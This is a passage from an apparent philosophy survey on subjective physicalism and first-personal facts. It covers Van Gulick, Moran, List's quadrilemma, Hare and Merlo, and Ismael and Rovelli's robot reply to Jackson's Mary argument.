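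Crane thinks physicalists can accept the inclusive version, but he interprets "aspects" more cautiously. On his reading, "an experience has such an aspect" means that nobody can know what the experience is like without having had such an experience. This makes the aspect easier to accept, but it restates the limit on Ben's knowledge without explaining it.

### Van Gulick's three steps

Van Gulick tries to explain why there should be such a limit. In his 2024 paper he argues that, on the right kind of physicalism, we should *expect* some physical facts to be epistemically subjective. He starts from two views that he thinks support each other. The first is that everything is physical, but that we need many kinds of concepts to understand it. Every economic event, for example, happens through physical events, but nobody should try to do economics with the concepts of physics. The second is a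 form of functionalism on which mental representations are tools. Possessing information is not like having a picture in the head. It consists in being able to use the information to deal with the world. His argument then has three steps:

1. **A definition of physical facts.** If physics fully specifies a fact, the fact is physical. If physical facts fully realise a further fact, that fact is physical too. By applying the second rule again and again, we can move from physics to chemistry, biology, psychology and society.
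2. **An account of content.** What a representation means depends on its functional role, especially on how it helps the creature to engage with whatever it represents. A representation can have some of these roles only within a creature that has the right abilities and organisation. A creature that lacks them cannot have a representation with that content.
3. **A claim about conscious minds.** Conscious minds understand themselves. They are aware of their own conscious states, and they are also systems that create, maintain and control themselves. The way such a mind represents itself is part of what makes it the mind it is.

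The representations Ana uses to be aware of her pain get their content from their role in this process of self-understanding. Ben has never felt pain, so nothing in his mind has the same role, and he can't have a representation with the same content. Van Gulick concludes that there are facts about Ana's pain that a person can understand only by having such experiences. But Ana's brain realises these facts, so by the first step they are physical.

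If this is right, Jackson's story contains a contradiction. Understanding some physical facts about seeing red would require having seen red, so Mary could not have known all the physical facts while she was in her room.

The first two steps would establish only that Ben cannot think about pain in the way Ana does. He might still understand the same fact through a different representation, such as a description of its functional role. Van Gulick needs the third step to rule this out. He holds that understanding, in this case, is both a way of knowing and a way of being, so one must instantiate the fact to understand it. This is the weakest part of the argument, because even if Ana's awareness of her pain helps to make it what it is, it does not obviously follow that nobody could fully understand the pain without having it.

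The argument also does little to explain why there is anything it is like to be in pain. Ana's zombie twin would have representations with the same functional roles, and they too would be unavailable to creatures organised differently. Van Gulick does not claim to have solved this problem, but he offers a suggestion that he calls speculative. On his view, an experience needs a subject, so looking for it in one small region of the brain is like trying to explain the value of a banknote by examining the note. He suggests that a brain becomes a subject when it integrates its information as if from the point of view of a single self, and that this integration brings the self and its experiences into existence together. A critic could still ask why integrating information should feel like anything.

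### Moran on the facts missing from Mary's books

In *Grounding physicalism and the knowledge argument*, Moran makes a bolder claim than Crane about what Mary learns. He thinks of facts as portions of reality, and holds that Mary did not know about one portion at all while she was in her room. Her lessons could have taught her every fundamental fact of physics, which Moran calls the narrowly physical facts. But she had not learned the fact about what red experiences are like. That fact is only broadly physical, because narrowly physical facts ground it.

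Moran does not think supervenience is enough to make this fact physical, because a necessitation dualist could accept supervenience too. He compares such a dualist to the philosopher G. E. Moore, who held that goodness is not a natural property, but also that two things alike in every natural respect must be equally good. Moran therefore relies on grounding, for three reasons. Grounded facts plausibly consist in the facts that ground them. The grounding facts also explain them. Finally, we count chemical and biological facts as physical because physics grounds them, so it would be arbitrary to treat facts about experience differently.

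Moran disagrees with Howell's inclusive version because he thinks that experiences and their qualities exist at a higher level and do not appear in fundamental physics. He also avoids saying that Mary *must* see red to know what it is like. Suppose she bangs her head, and by a fluke her brain becomes exactly like that of someone who remembers seeing red. If what people know depends only on the state of their brains, she would then know what red is like without ever having seen it. Moran adds that some theists might say an all-knowing God knows what pain is like but never suffers it. Howell, by contrast, says in his 2007 paper that God could not fully understand a sensation of red without having one.

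Moran can remain neutral here because he needs only the claim that Mary, as Jackson describes her, lacks the concept required to think about the fact. People normally get this concept by having the experience, but a blow to the head might also supply it. If so, the fact is not strictly epistemically subjective, though in practice this does not help Ben.

Crane finds it implausible to deny that Mary knows all the physical facts, because physics would then remain incomplete until physicists had certain experiences. Moran and Van Gulick can reply that Mary could complete *physics* in her room, and that the facts she is missing belong to higher levels. To this extent, they and Crane disagree about what "physical" means. More substantially, they also disagree about whether there is more in the world than Mary's physics books mention.

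### Is the link between brain and experience brute?

All these views face a difficulty because they imply that the physical facts settle how Ana's pain feels, but that nobody could deduce how it feels from those facts alone. Chalmers and Jackson have argued that the claim that some facts necessitate others must be supported by such a deduction. Without one, the connection between brain and experience looks like a brute fact, and a dualist who believes in necessary connections could accept it too.

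Moran answers that grounding can explain why one fact necessitates another, so no deduction is needed. Explanation in general does not require deduction. We can explain why a radiator is hot by saying that somebody turned on the heating, even though, as David Hume taught, nobody can deduce an effect from its cause by reason alone.

Moran also follows the American philosopher Jonathan Schaffer in doubting that we can deduce even the facts of chemistry. Suppose two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom are arranged in the usual way. Some philosophers hold that there are only three atoms there, while others think there is also a water molecule. Even an ideal reasoner could not refute the first group by logic alone. If chemical facts are physical without being deducible, facts about experience could be too.

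The comparison with atoms and molecules helps Moran less than he needs it to. Once we accept that atoms make up a molecule, we can learn a great deal about what the molecule is like from how they are arranged. But if Ben accepts that Ana's brain state grounds an experience, he still doesn't know how it feels. Moran can explain part of the difference by saying that Ben lacks the concept of the experience, but he also thinks that even someone with the concept might need to know laws specifying which physical facts ground which experiences. Dualists such as Chalmers also believe in laws connecting brains and experiences. Under Moran's laws an experience consists in physical facts, whereas under a dualist's it accompanies them, and no experiment could show which kind of law we have. Moran acknowledges that some philosophers think a dualist could accept grounding too.

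He also mentions the option of denying that grounds always necessitate what they ground. A physicalist could then accept that zombies are possible. But this option has a serious drawback, because on the weak definition that List uses, physicalism is false if the physical facts do not necessitate all the others.

Howell can say that there is no link to explain, because there is only one property. A dualist who thinks that pain necessarily accompanies a brain state believes in two. Howell prefers one mainly for a causal reason. If the feeling were a separate property, Ana's arm would apparently have moved without it, whereas nobody could remove an inseparable aspect and leave the physical cause in place. But this dualist can also say that nobody could remove the feeling and leave the cause, so inseparability alone does not show that the hurting helps to move her arm. Showing that the hurting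 and the cause are one property would do so, but Howell's case for that depends on how he counts properties.

The objection shows that subjective physicalists need more than necessitation to distinguish themselves from dualists, but it does not refute their view. Howell acknowledges that the two positions are close, calling the property dualist perhaps the subjective physicalist's "closest friend".

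### Does subjective physicalism concede too much?

List objects that anyone who accepts facts that no book can teach has gone beyond the usual physicalist picture and has conceded "at least a core part" of the case against physicalism. Subjective physicalists do give up the hope, shared by many physicalists, that science could one day state every fact. Someone who became a physicalist because of that hope may well feel that little of physicalism is left.

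Crane replies that the best reason for being a physicalist was always the argument from physical causes, which does not require physics to be able to explain or express everything. List's own definition of physicalism also counts against his charge, because Howell accepts supervenience while denying that Ben can learn everything from his books.

The charge has more force against the versions that add properties that are not part of physics. But Van Gulick and Moran go no further than other non-reductive physicalists, who accept that some economic and biological facts are not part of physics either. They differ from these physicalists only if facts about experience are a special case. Those facts may be special, since Ben cannot get the concepts he needs by studying, but this is a limit on how he can learn about the world and does not by itself add anything to it.

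List's stronger point is that Crane's and Howell's subjective facts do not seem to be first-personal. Howell himself says that his view only superficially resembles views based on indexicals. A physicalist can therefore accept everything Howell says about Mary and still have no answer to someone who thinks Ana's "I am in pain" states a first-personal fact.

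## The case that first-personal facts are real and not physical, 2005 to 2026

Suppose it is raining at noon on Tuesday while Ana lies in the scanner. The sentence "It is raining" is true at noon but false by evening, when the sky has cleared, whereas "It is raining at noon on Tuesday" is still true that evening and will be true in a hundred years. Some philosophers of time think there is only the dated fact, which people can report at noon by saying "It is raining". Others think there is also the plain fact that it is raining, which obtains at noon and later stops obtaining.

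In *Tense and reality* (2005), the philosopher Kit Fine raised the same question about people. If Ana is in pain and Cleo is not, "Ana is in pain" is true whoever says it, but "I am in pain" is true when Ana says it and false when Cleo does. Either reality itself is first-personal, or we describe an impersonal reality from a first-person point of view. Fine worked out what it would take for reality to be first-personal, but he did not endorse the idea. Several philosophers have since defended or developed versions of it.

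Builes explains what a first-personal fact would be by comparing it with contingent and temporary facts. A contingent fact obtains in some possible worlds but not others, a temporary fact obtains at some times but not others, and a first-personal fact obtains from some points of view but not others. Few people think contingent or temporary facts are incoherent, so we need a reason to think first-personal facts are.

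Nearly everyone accepts that "I am in pain" is true for Ana and false for Cleo. A first-person realist who is in pain also believes that "I am in pain" is simply true, even though it is not true from every point of view. Merlo explains in *Subjectivism and the Mental* that someone who thinks tense is real similarly believes that it is raining, full stop, and not merely that it is raining relative to noon. Merlo uses "point of view" to mean a way that reality is for a subject, whether or not she notices it, rather than an opinion or what she can see from where she is standing.

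### Lipman's standpoints

Lipman states the view more formally. He writes "@s(p)" for "from the standpoint of s, p". If Lucy is looking at a red tomato, then @Lucy(the tomato appears red). People have standpoints in this sense, but stones presumably do not. Lipman then claims that different facts obtain from different standpoints. For some p and q, and some subjects s1 and s2:

- @s1(p), but not @s1(q)
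- @s2(q), but not @s2(p)

For example, s1 might be Ana and p "it hurts", while s2 is Cleo and q is "something smells of coffee". Lipman means that the world itself differs between Ana and Cleo, not just that they have different experiences, which would be trivial. He compares this to a sunflower that is straight now and will be bent later. While the sunflower is straight, he thinks there are two facts, that it is straight and that it is straight at that moment. Likewise, he thinks Ana's being in pain consists, at least in part, in two facts, that @Ana(it hurts) and that it hurts.

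The fact that @Ana(it hurts) obtains from everyone's standpoint. Ben and Cleo can both truly say that it hurts from Ana's standpoint, and a physicalist can take this as another way of saying that Ana is in pain. The fact that it hurts, with no mention of Ana, would be first-personal. Lipman and his opponents therefore disagree about whether there is any such fact in addition to the one about Ana.

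Lipman thinks we need first-personal facts to explain how one person understands another's experience. If Cleo wants to think about what Ana's pain is like, thinking that it hurts relative to Ana is not enough. She has to put herself in Ana's place and think, in effect, "it hurts", without coming to believe that she is in pain herself. Lipman calls this an immersive representation. He argues that if there were no fact that it hurts, full stop, Cleo would not need to represent one to understand Ana's pain. By comparison, nobody thinks there is a fact that Lucy is taller without being taller than someone, or that we have to represent her that way to understand anything.

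If this is right, no objective account can fully capture what it is to be in pain. An objective account can't be given from the standpoint of only some subjects, but anyone who thinks "it hurts" takes up the standpoint of exactly those who are in pain. Nagel reached a similar conclusion from a claim about who can understand an experience, whereas Lipman starts with a claim about what experiences are.

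But the argument depends on taking Cleo's immersive thought to be a description, which can be true or false. A physicalist could say instead that Cleo is using her imagination to simulate Ana's state. A simulation can be more or less like the original without being true or false. Lipman admits that his account of immersive thought is a substantial assumption, which we should judge by how useful it turns out to be. He also denies that his view of experience is by itself non-physicalist. To conclude from first-personal facts that physicalism is false, we need a further premise about what physical facts are like.

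### List's first-personal argument

List supplies that premise. His argument runs as follows:

1. Some facts about subjective experience are first-personal.
2. Physical facts, as people ordinarily understand them, are third-personal.
3. First-personal facts do not supervene on third-personal facts.
4. Some facts about subjective experience therefore do not supervene on the physical facts, and physicalism is false.

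The conclusion follows from the premises. The argument avoids the usual replies to Jackson and Chalmers because it doesn't assume that we could deduce every fact from the physical facts or that whatever we can conceive of is possible.

List supports the second premise with the history of science. Astronomers stopped putting the earth at the centre of the universe, and physicists later gave up the idea that any frame of reference is privileged. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that objective facts stay the same when we change our frame of reference. On this view, a fact that held for Ana but not for Cleo would not belong in physics. List allows that some interpretations of quantum mechanics may include facts that depend on an observer, but he doesn't think these interpretations represent the ordinary understanding of physics.

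We can derive the third premise using centred worlds, the pairs of a world and an individual that Lewis used to describe his two gods. Let *w* be the actual world, in which Ana is in pain and Cleo is not. "Ana is in pain" is true at both (*w*, Ana) and (*w*, Cleo), because its truth depends only on the world. "I am in pain" is true at (*w*, Ana) but not at (*w*, Cleo), even though every third-personal fact is the same at both. List concludes that the third-personal facts do not determine the first-personal ones.

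Lewis would have accepted everything in this derivation except the conclusion. Supervenience concerns how things could have been, and for Lewis (*w*, Ana) and (*w*, Cleo) are two positions within one way things could have been. Moving from one pair to the other shows a failure of supervenience only if the pairs represent two ways for reality to be, which requires that reality include first-personal facts. List accepts a version of this point, since he says we can restate the third premise as "*If* there are first-personal facts, they do not supervene on third-personal facts". That conditional is hard to deny, but the argument then depends mostly on the first premise.

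The argument may also prove too much. "It is noon now" can't be deduced from a timetable of the universe, just as "I am Ana" can't be deduced from a list of its inhabitants. If the second and third premises are true of "I", similar premises seem to be true of "now", and facts about the time would then threaten physicalism too. List recognises the parallel and says that we could state the argument in terms of indexical facts in general, but he thinks facts about experience are much richer than facts about the date. A physicalist may reasonably take the parallel as a sign that the difficulty has little to do with minds.

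### Why dualists have the same problem

Chalmers compares his dualism to the introduction of electromagnetic fields in the nineteenth century. Physicists could not explain electricity and magnetism with the properties Newton had recognised, so James Clerk Maxwell and others added new ones. Chalmers proposes adding the properties that make up what experiences are like, and looking for laws that connect them to the brain.

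List objects that such additions leave the inventory just as impersonal as before. Suppose we record which of these new properties each person's experiences have. The record will show that Ana's experience has the painful property and Cleo's does not. Both women can agree that the record is correct, but it will not identify which of them is me. The same is true if physical things have an inner, experiential aspect that physics does not describe, as Russellian monists hold.

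The philosopher Benj Hellie considers the person called Hellie, "the Hellie-subject", and asks, "why is it me?" He calls this the vertiginous question. He wants to know why one subject's pains are the ones he feels. Chalmers could explain that the Hellie-subject has one set of experiences and the Chalmers-subject has another, but that explanation treats the two subjects alike. Hellie calls views that put all subjects on a par in this way egalitarian, and he rejects them.

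List considers the reply that it is a brute fact that I am this person, and that nobody should expect an explanation. He is willing to accept that there is none, but he objects that dualists and physicalists cannot include this fact in their picture of the world, because everything in that picture is the same for everyone.

If he is right, the first-personal argument against physicalism also refutes dualism, so it can't help us choose between them. Its target would be the assumption they share, that a complete account of reality could be the same for everyone.

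### Is "I am in pain" the same fact as "Ana is in pain"?

The physicalist's best reply is that there is no extra fact to accommodate, because Ben can state the same fact by saying "She is in pain". The American philosopher David Kaplan's influential account of indexicals supports this reply. "I" always refers to whoever is speaking, so once we know who said "I am in pain", and when, we know what it takes for the statement to be true.

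List's first answer appeals to how the world appears to each of us. He cites Chalmers, who wrote in 1996 that it is easy to explain why David Chalmers speaks truly when he says "I am David Chalmers", but that this is different from the indexical fact that he himself is David Chalmers. Chalmers thought that the indexical fact, even if not objective, is about "the world as I find it". A physicalist can agree that Ana would find it informative to learn that she is Ana but, like Perry, explain this by the way she thinks about herself.

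List (2023), in *A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness*, gives a second answer. A reviewer had pointed out that one can believe in facts of one kind and also think that they reduce to facts of another, just as one can believe in chairs without believing that facts about chairs are anything over and above facts about particles. First-personal facts might likewise exist but reduce to third-personal ones. List replies that this misses what makes a fact first-personal. When we move from Ana's perspective to Cleo's, the first-personal facts change but the third-personal facts do not. He infers that first-personal facts do not supervene on third-personal ones, and so cannot reduce to them. He therefore treats irreducibility as a consequence of realism about first-personal facts, not as an extra assumption.

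This is a fair reply to someone who claims that some facts vary between subjects but also reduces them to facts that do not. But it begs the question against a physicalist who denies that any fact varies in this way. She agrees that something changes when we move from Ana to Cleo, but she thinks it is what each would state by saying "I am in pain". Ana states that Ana is in pain, which is a fact, while Cleo would state that Cleo is in pain, which is not. Similarly, a woman walking north along a river may truly say "The mill is on the left", while a man walking south along the same path may truly say that it is not, even though the mill's position does not vary between them.

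List partly concedes this. He suspects that people who are reluctant to accept irreducible first-personal facts do not really accept first-person realism, and he says they can reject it. His reply therefore clarifies what first-person realists believe but gives no reason to accept their view.

List's argument against physicalism has a related weakness. He criticises some older arguments because their first premise, that experience could have been different while everything physical stayed the same, restates their conclusion. His own first premise is not quite as close to his conclusion, because a philosopher could accept first-personal facts and hold that some are physical. But if physical facts are third-personal, anyone who accepts first-personal facts in List's sense has already given up physicalism. First-person realists therefore need independent reasons to believe these facts exist.

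### Reasons to believe in first-personal facts

Merlo relies on an intuition that if he wrote a book called "The World As I Found It", one person, Giovanni, would have a unique role in it. Other people have pains and fears, he says, but only Giovanni's are really painful and frightening, so he calls them PAINS and FEARS. A sceptic will say that Giovanni's pains are special only because they are Merlo's own. Merlo replies that his shoes are his own too, but he isn't tempted to think that they are SHOES. If the sceptic says that each person's pains are special *for* that person, Merlo agrees but insists that his are also special without qualification.

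The example of the shoes shows that ownership is not enough to explain the intuition. But people are related to their pains in ways that they are not related to their shoes. Ana's pain pulls her arm back, fills her attention and makes her want it to stop, and Cleo's pains do none of this to Ana. We would expect a creature connected to its own states in these ways to find those states uniquely vivid, whether or not reality singled them out. Merlo anticipates a similar explanation based on introspection, and answers that he can't find any single act of looking inward. He adds that his pains would still be special even if he knew other people's as directly as his own. If "directly" means that he would feel them, however, it is not clear that they would still be other people's.

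Builes gives an argument about relief, modelled on one about time that the philosopher Arthur Prior gave in 1959. Prior observed that after a painful experience we say "Thank goodness that's over". We may have known all along the date on which the pain would end, so that is not what we are thankful for. Builes imagines waking up in a hospital with no memory of who he is. A voice on the intercom announces that there are two patients, David and Bob, who have both lost their memories. Bob will have a very painful operation at noon, and David will not. At noon nothing happens to Builes, and he thinks, "Thank goodness I'm David!" He already knew everything the voice had said about David and Bob, so he seems to be relieved about a first-personal fact.

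The patient is relieved about something he did not know before, but Lewis and Perry have already shown how to describe what he learns without adding to the facts. He learns which position in the world is his, and his relief is no more mysterious than Perry's decision to straighten his own sack of sugar. An attitude can depend on where someone is in the world even if no fact obtains only from that position.

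Another of Builes's examples challenges Lewis further. A universe contains only two planets, Castor and Pollux, which are exactly alike, and one of them is about to vanish. We may doubt whether there are two possibilities here or only one described in two ways. But if you live on one of the planets and your perfect twin lives on the other, it seems obvious that there are two possibilities, since you survive in one and die in the other. Lewis would say that there is one possible world, with two positions in it that you might occupy. Builes replies that there seem to be two things that might happen *in the world*, not just two descriptions that might apply to you.

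Many people will share his intuition. But a physicalist need not follow Lewis in this, and could say that both versions of the story contain two possibilities, because it matters which planet vanishes even though the planets are alike. On this view, we just notice the difference more readily when our own life depends on it. Builes has separate reasons for rejecting that view, partly from physics, and his argument works only for people who share them.

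Builes also defends first-personal facts against Chalmers's later position. By 2012 Chalmers held that an ideal reasoner could work out every truth from the fundamental truths, except truths about who one is and what time it is. He thought the exception was harmless, because even in a fully objective world we should expect people to have thoughts, such as "I am David", that nobody could deduce from an impersonal description. Builes answers that we could deduce only that various people say "I" and speak truly, which is a fact about the word "I" and seems to leave open whether *I* exist at all.

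Builes anticipates the response that we don't need first-personal facts to explain why people believe in them. What causes Ana to say "I am Ana, and it might have been otherwise" is all in her brain, and Ben could trace it without mentioning a first-personal fact. Builes says that a similar explanation would discredit our belief in consciousness, since Ben could trace the causes of everything Ana says about her pain. This is a problem for dualists, but much less of one for identity theorists. If the pain is a brain process, Ben's explanation includes it and so doesn't discredit belief in it. A first-person realist can't say the same about the fact that I am Ana, because on her view Ben can't study that fact. Jackson gave up dualism partly because he came to think that qualia didn't cause his belief in them, and first-person realists face much the same worry about first-personal facts.

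The story of Mary doesn't support first-personal facts either. Kuijper (2025), in *The Irreducible Subjectivity of Consciousness and its Metaphysical Consequences*, argues that because Mary learns something by experiencing it first-personally, she learns a fact that obtains only from her point of view. But how a person learns a fact does not determine for whom it obtains. What Mary learns about seeing red was true of other people all along, and Cleo can know what Ana's pain is like without being in pain. A first-personal fact has to be something beyond what Cleo knows.

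### The quadrilemma

The comparison with time also raises a problem among first-person realists. In 1908 the British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart argued that time is unreal. Fine reconstructed the argument as a conflict between four assumptions: that tensed facts are part of reality, that no time is privileged, that facts obtain absolutely rather than relative to a time, and that reality is not contradictory. *Kit Fine on Tense and Reality* (2016) explains that Fine, unlike McTaggart, wanted to show that there are several alternatives to denying the reality of tense.

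List's quadrilemma, published in 2025, adapts this conflict to conscious subjects. He argues that the following four claims cannot all be true:

- **First-person realism:** everyone who is conscious has first-personal facts of her own.
- **Non-solipsism:** I am not the only one who is conscious.
- **Non-fragmentation:** the facts that make up a world can all hold together.
- **One world:** there is only a single world.

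To prove this, let X be everything Ana is experiencing at a given moment, including the pain, and let Y be everything Cleo is experiencing. Nobody could be in both total states at once.

1. By non-solipsism, Ana and Cleo are both real subjects.
2. By first-person realism, there is a fact that Ana would express by saying "I am in state X", and a fact that Cleo would express by saying "I am in state Y".
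3. There is no perspective from which both facts obtain, because a subject who is in X is not in Y. As first-personal facts, they cannot hold together.
4. If there is only one world, it contains both facts.
5. By non-fragmentation, all the facts in that world can hold together, which contradicts step 3.

List accepts that Ana's being in X is compatible with Cleo's being in Y, but says that those are third-personal facts. It is also compatible for "I am in state X" to be true from Ana's perspective and "I am in state Y" to be true from Cleo's. But these facts are third-personal too, because they are the same for everyone, and Ben can accept both. Reading the facts in step 2 this way therefore avoids the contradiction only by giving up first-person realism.

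DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, identify a further assumption, that facts hold absolutely and not relative to something else. A philosopher could avoid the contradiction by treating first-personal facts as relative to subjects, but DeBrota and List doubt that such facts would still be first-personal.

List shows that any three of the four claims are consistent, so there are four ways out.

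### Four ways out

Most philosophers, including physicalists and dualists such as Chalmers, explicitly or implicitly deny that there are first-personal facts. They can accept that Ana's pain is real and that it is hers, but not that there is a fact that it is *my* pain, if this means more than that it belongs to the person thinking about it.

The American philosopher Caspar Hare accepts that there are first-personal facts and privileges one subject, himself. According to his egocentric presentism, only the things he is directly aware of have the special property of being present. Other people can be in pain, in the sense that they have states that function as pain does. But when he and another man are both suffering, he says, "Mine is present and his is absent." Hare accepts the startling consequence that creatures lived and died for millions of years without any present experiences, which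 began only after he was born.

One attraction of the view is that it would justify my caring more about my own pain than about a stranger's, because only my pain would be present. If no one is special, it is hard to see why that attitude is reasonable. Fine nevertheless called it "metaphysically preposterous" to suppose that, of all people, *I* am the privileged one.

Merlo also privileges a single point of view, but he attributes the special property to his mental states rather than to the objects he is aware of. This avoids some awkward questions that Hare's view raises, such as whether the back of a table and its atoms are present when the table Hare is looking at is present. Merlo stresses that his privilege is not an objective fact, since from Cleo's point of view, Cleo is the special one. List reads this as a subtle way of weakening the claim that other subjects are real, though he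 thinks Merlo might be able to keep that claim and give up one of the other claims instead.

In defence of such views, Merlo and Builes point out that we already treat other things as privileged. Most people believe that the present time is special, although every other time was or will be present, and that the actual world is special, although other worlds might have been actual. Someone who rejects all privilege as arbitrary would have to say that a world with talking donkeys is as real as ours. This is a good reply to the charge that privilege is always arbitrary. But there is an obvious reason to treat the actual world as special, because the talking donkeys do not exist, whereas Cleo exists and is as conscious as Ana. The parallel with time is closer, but it will not persuade philosophers who think that all times are equally real.

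Another option is to give up non-fragmentation. On this view, one world contains both Ana's and Cleo's first-personal facts. Each subject's facts form a coherent fragment, but the fragments do not fit together into a coherent whole. According to Conitzer (2020), Fine prefers this version of first-person realism, though he recommends it only to people who are already realists. Lipman is sympathetic to it, and Kuijper accepts it.

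Lipman derives the incoherence from two assumptions. The first is that whatever obtains from someone's standpoint obtains, full stop. The second is that whenever something fails to obtain from a person's standpoint, its negation obtains from that standpoint. It hurts from Ana's standpoint, so it hurts. It does not hurt from Cleo's standpoint, so from her standpoint it is not the case that it hurts, and therefore it is not the case that it hurts, which contradicts the first conclusion. Lipman mentions several ways to avoid this without privileging anyone. For example, perhaps only facts about how things appear carry over from a standpoint to the world. The world would then contain the hurting and the smell of coffee, but not the absence of either.

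This is more promising than List's proof might suggest, because Lipman's first-personal facts are stated without the word "I". "It hurts" and "Something smells of coffee" are compatible, whereas "I am in state X" and "I am in state Y" are not. However, if a world can contain everyone's appearances, it is less clear what a fact such as "it hurts" adds to the fact that it hurts from Ana's standpoint. People who accept fragments avoid this question, but they have to explain what it means for reality to contain facts that cannot all hold, since logicians and scientists normally treat a self-contradictory description as mistaken.

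List himself tentatively prefers to give up the claim that there is one world, and *The many-worlds theory of consciousness* (List 2022) sets out his alternative. On this view, each conscious subject has a first-personally centred world, which contains all the third-personal facts and that subject's first-personal facts. The same facts about the weather, the scanner and who is in pain therefore hold in Ana's world and Cleo's, but "I am in pain" is a fact only in Ana's. All these worlds are equally real, but only one is present for each subject. They share the impersonal world that science describes. List compares his view with Lewis's belief that other possible worlds are as real as ours, although Lewis's worlds also differ in their third-personal facts.

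The theory is coherent, and nobody in it is privileged over anyone else. But it may not give first-person realists what they wanted. DeBrota and List complain that a list of relative facts, such as that "I am Christian" is true relative to Christian, leaves open which person on the list I am. A list of subjective worlds seems to leave this open too. Ben can agree that Ana's world is present for Ana and Cleo's is present for Cleo, along with everything else on the list. Builes mentions the same worry about both fragments and many worlds. The main arguments for first-person realism imply that I am special absolutely, not just within one fragment or world among many.

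First-person realists who privilege one subject can answer Hellie's question, but they must either treat other people as less than full subjects or explain how the privilege can be real when everyone else has an equal claim to it. Those who treat all subjects alike must give up the idea of a single coherent world, and may face Hellie's question again.

Physicalists can use the quadrilemma to argue that there are no first-personal facts, because other people are conscious, there is one world, and its facts are consistent. The argument is valid, and most people believe its premises before they have read any philosophy. But it doesn't support physicalism in particular, since dualists can use it too. Physicalists who use it also have to accept that when Ana thinks "Of all the people in this building, *I* am the one in pain", no fact makes her thought true except that Ana is in pain. Hare finds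 the existence of something more "the most obvious thing in the world". It is almost as obvious that other people are in pain just as we are, and nobody has found a way to believe both without denying either that there is one world or that its facts are consistent.

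## First-person and third-person accounts as two physical perspectives, 2007 to 2026

List's argument against physicalism assumes that physical facts are the same for everyone. Some philosophers and physicists think this overlooks that whoever knows a physical fact is also a physical thing, with its own place, history and state. If they are right, physicalists should expect Ana to know her pain in a way that Ben does not, because she is the one in pain.

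### The dot on the map

The philosopher Jenann Ismael developed this idea in her 2007 book *The Situated Self*. People have one view of themselves from the inside and another from science, and Ismael writes in *Précis of The Situated Self* (2011) that they have "no idea of how to fuse them". She argues that both views can belong to a single mind that uses a model of the world and marks its own place in it.

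A red dot labelled "you are here" on a shopping centre map works in a similar way. Rupert (2007), in a review also titled *The Situated Self*, explains that the dot refers to a place partly by being at that place. If someone carried the map to another floor, the dot would be wrong, although nothing printed on the map had changed. Price (2012), in *Abusing One's Position*, recalls a man at an American airport who found the words "You are here" in the key beside the map and concluded that he and his companion were off the map.

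Ismael thinks human minds need something like the dot to guide action. The brain combines information from the senses into a model of its surroundings, treats its own situation as something that can vary, and compares ways of reaching its goals. To use the model, Ana has to connect her current experience with a particular person, place and time in it. Ismael thinks "I" marks the standpoint from which a mind does this, and that we don't need an inner substance to explain why Ana's thoughts belong together.

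The dot helps someone who is lost, but Chalmers had argued that never having seen red is a different problem. Ismael's example for experience is the sentence "His hair was as black as the ink in which these words are written." The sentence represents a colour by having it. Someone who hears it read aloud can fully understand it but has to see the page to find out how black the hair was. Ismael thinks experiences work similarly. The taste of salt carries information about food, but it also has properties of its own, which a person can use to think about the taste itself.

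This resembles Papineau's comparison with quotation marks. Ismael accepts that experiences are physical but denies that our concepts of them are concepts of physical properties. If they were, Ana's concept of her pain would also apply to the same physical property in Cleo's brain, which Ismael finds objectionable. Rupert complains that this leaves it unclear what the concept does apply to. If Ana's concept covered only her own states, Cleo could not use her own concept to know what Ana's pain is like. A physicalist would do better to let the concept apply to both women.

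### Knowing about a state and being in it

Ismael later wrote a short reply to Jackson with Carlo Rovelli, an Italian theoretical physicist. Ismael and Rovelli (2025), in *A response to Mary*, accept that Mary learns something she could not have learned from a third-person perspective. They argue that physicalists should have expected this:

1. If physicalism is true, knowing something is a physical state of the person who knows it. For Mary to know whether Robert is in China or India, something in her brain has to differ depending on where he is.
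2. Knowing what happens in other people's brains when they see red is therefore one physical state of Mary's. They call this a K-state.
3. The state she is in after seeing red, in which she knows what red looks like, is also physical. They call this an R-state.
4. A person can be in the K-state without being in the R-state, so complete third-person knowledge need not include first-person knowledge.

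They compare Mary to a computer that detects whether other computers are broken. If this computer breaks, it enters a new state, different from the state of detecting a fault. It could have had all possible information about broken computers without being broken itself.

On this view, Mary lacked some physical knowledge while she was in her room, because she had never been in the R-state. Van Gulick says something similar, but he relies on a theory of how representations get their content, whereas Ismael and Rovelli need only the premise that knowledge is physical. They try to show only that Mary's story gives us no reason to reject physicalism, not that physicalism is true.

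They also accuse Jackson of assuming that physicalism is false, because he treats knowledge as if it existed outside the physical world. This seems unfair, because Jackson asked what Mary's new knowledge is about. Someone can accept that all knowledge is physical and still ask whether Mary's books contained the fact she learns when she sees red, just as a librarian can believe that every book is made of paper and still ask whether two books describe the same events.

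### Three robots and a lit bulb

Ismael and Rovelli illustrate their view with small robots moving around a room. Each has a light bulb, which comes on when the robot reaches a red spot on the floor and then stays on. Each robot also has sensors and a memory that records every robot's position, including its own, and which robots have lit bulbs.

Suppose there are three robots, Mary, Otto and Pia, and the room is a row of five squares with the red spot on square 3.

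| Moment | What has happened | Contents of all three memories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Otto has reached the red spot | Mary: 1, off. Otto: 3, on. Pia: 5, off. |
| 2 | Otto has moved away and Mary has reached the spot | Mary: 3, on. Otto: 4, on. Pia: 5, off. |
| 3 | Mary has gone back to where she started | Mary: 1, on. Otto: 4, on. Pia: 5, off. |

Ismael and Rovelli say that a robot "knows" a physical fact if we can learn it by reading the robot's memory, and "knows what it is like" to be at the red spot if it has been there. The physical facts in the story are the robots' positions, the states of their bulbs and the contents of their memories. Since all the memories record the same things, anyone who knows how the robots work can learn all these facts from any one memory.

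At moment 1, Mary therefore knows every physical fact but doesn't know what it is like to be at the spot. At moment 2 she knows what it is like, and her lit bulb is as physical as anything in her memory. At moment 3, Pia's memory contains everything there is to know about Mary's bulb, but Pia's own bulb is still off.

The story is consistent, but it depends on counting a lit bulb as knowledge. If the red spot scratched the robots' paint instead, we could still say that a scratched robot "knows what it is like" to have been there, but we would only be renaming the scratch. Howell's salt pill example raised the same difficulty, because being in a state doesn't always teach a person anything.

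The bulb carries information, since it is lit only if the robot has been at the spot. But once Mary's bulb is on, this information is in Pia's memory too. If knowledge is information, the bulb gives Mary nothing that Pia lacks. If knowing what something is like is not information, we still need to explain why the lit bulb counts as knowledge.

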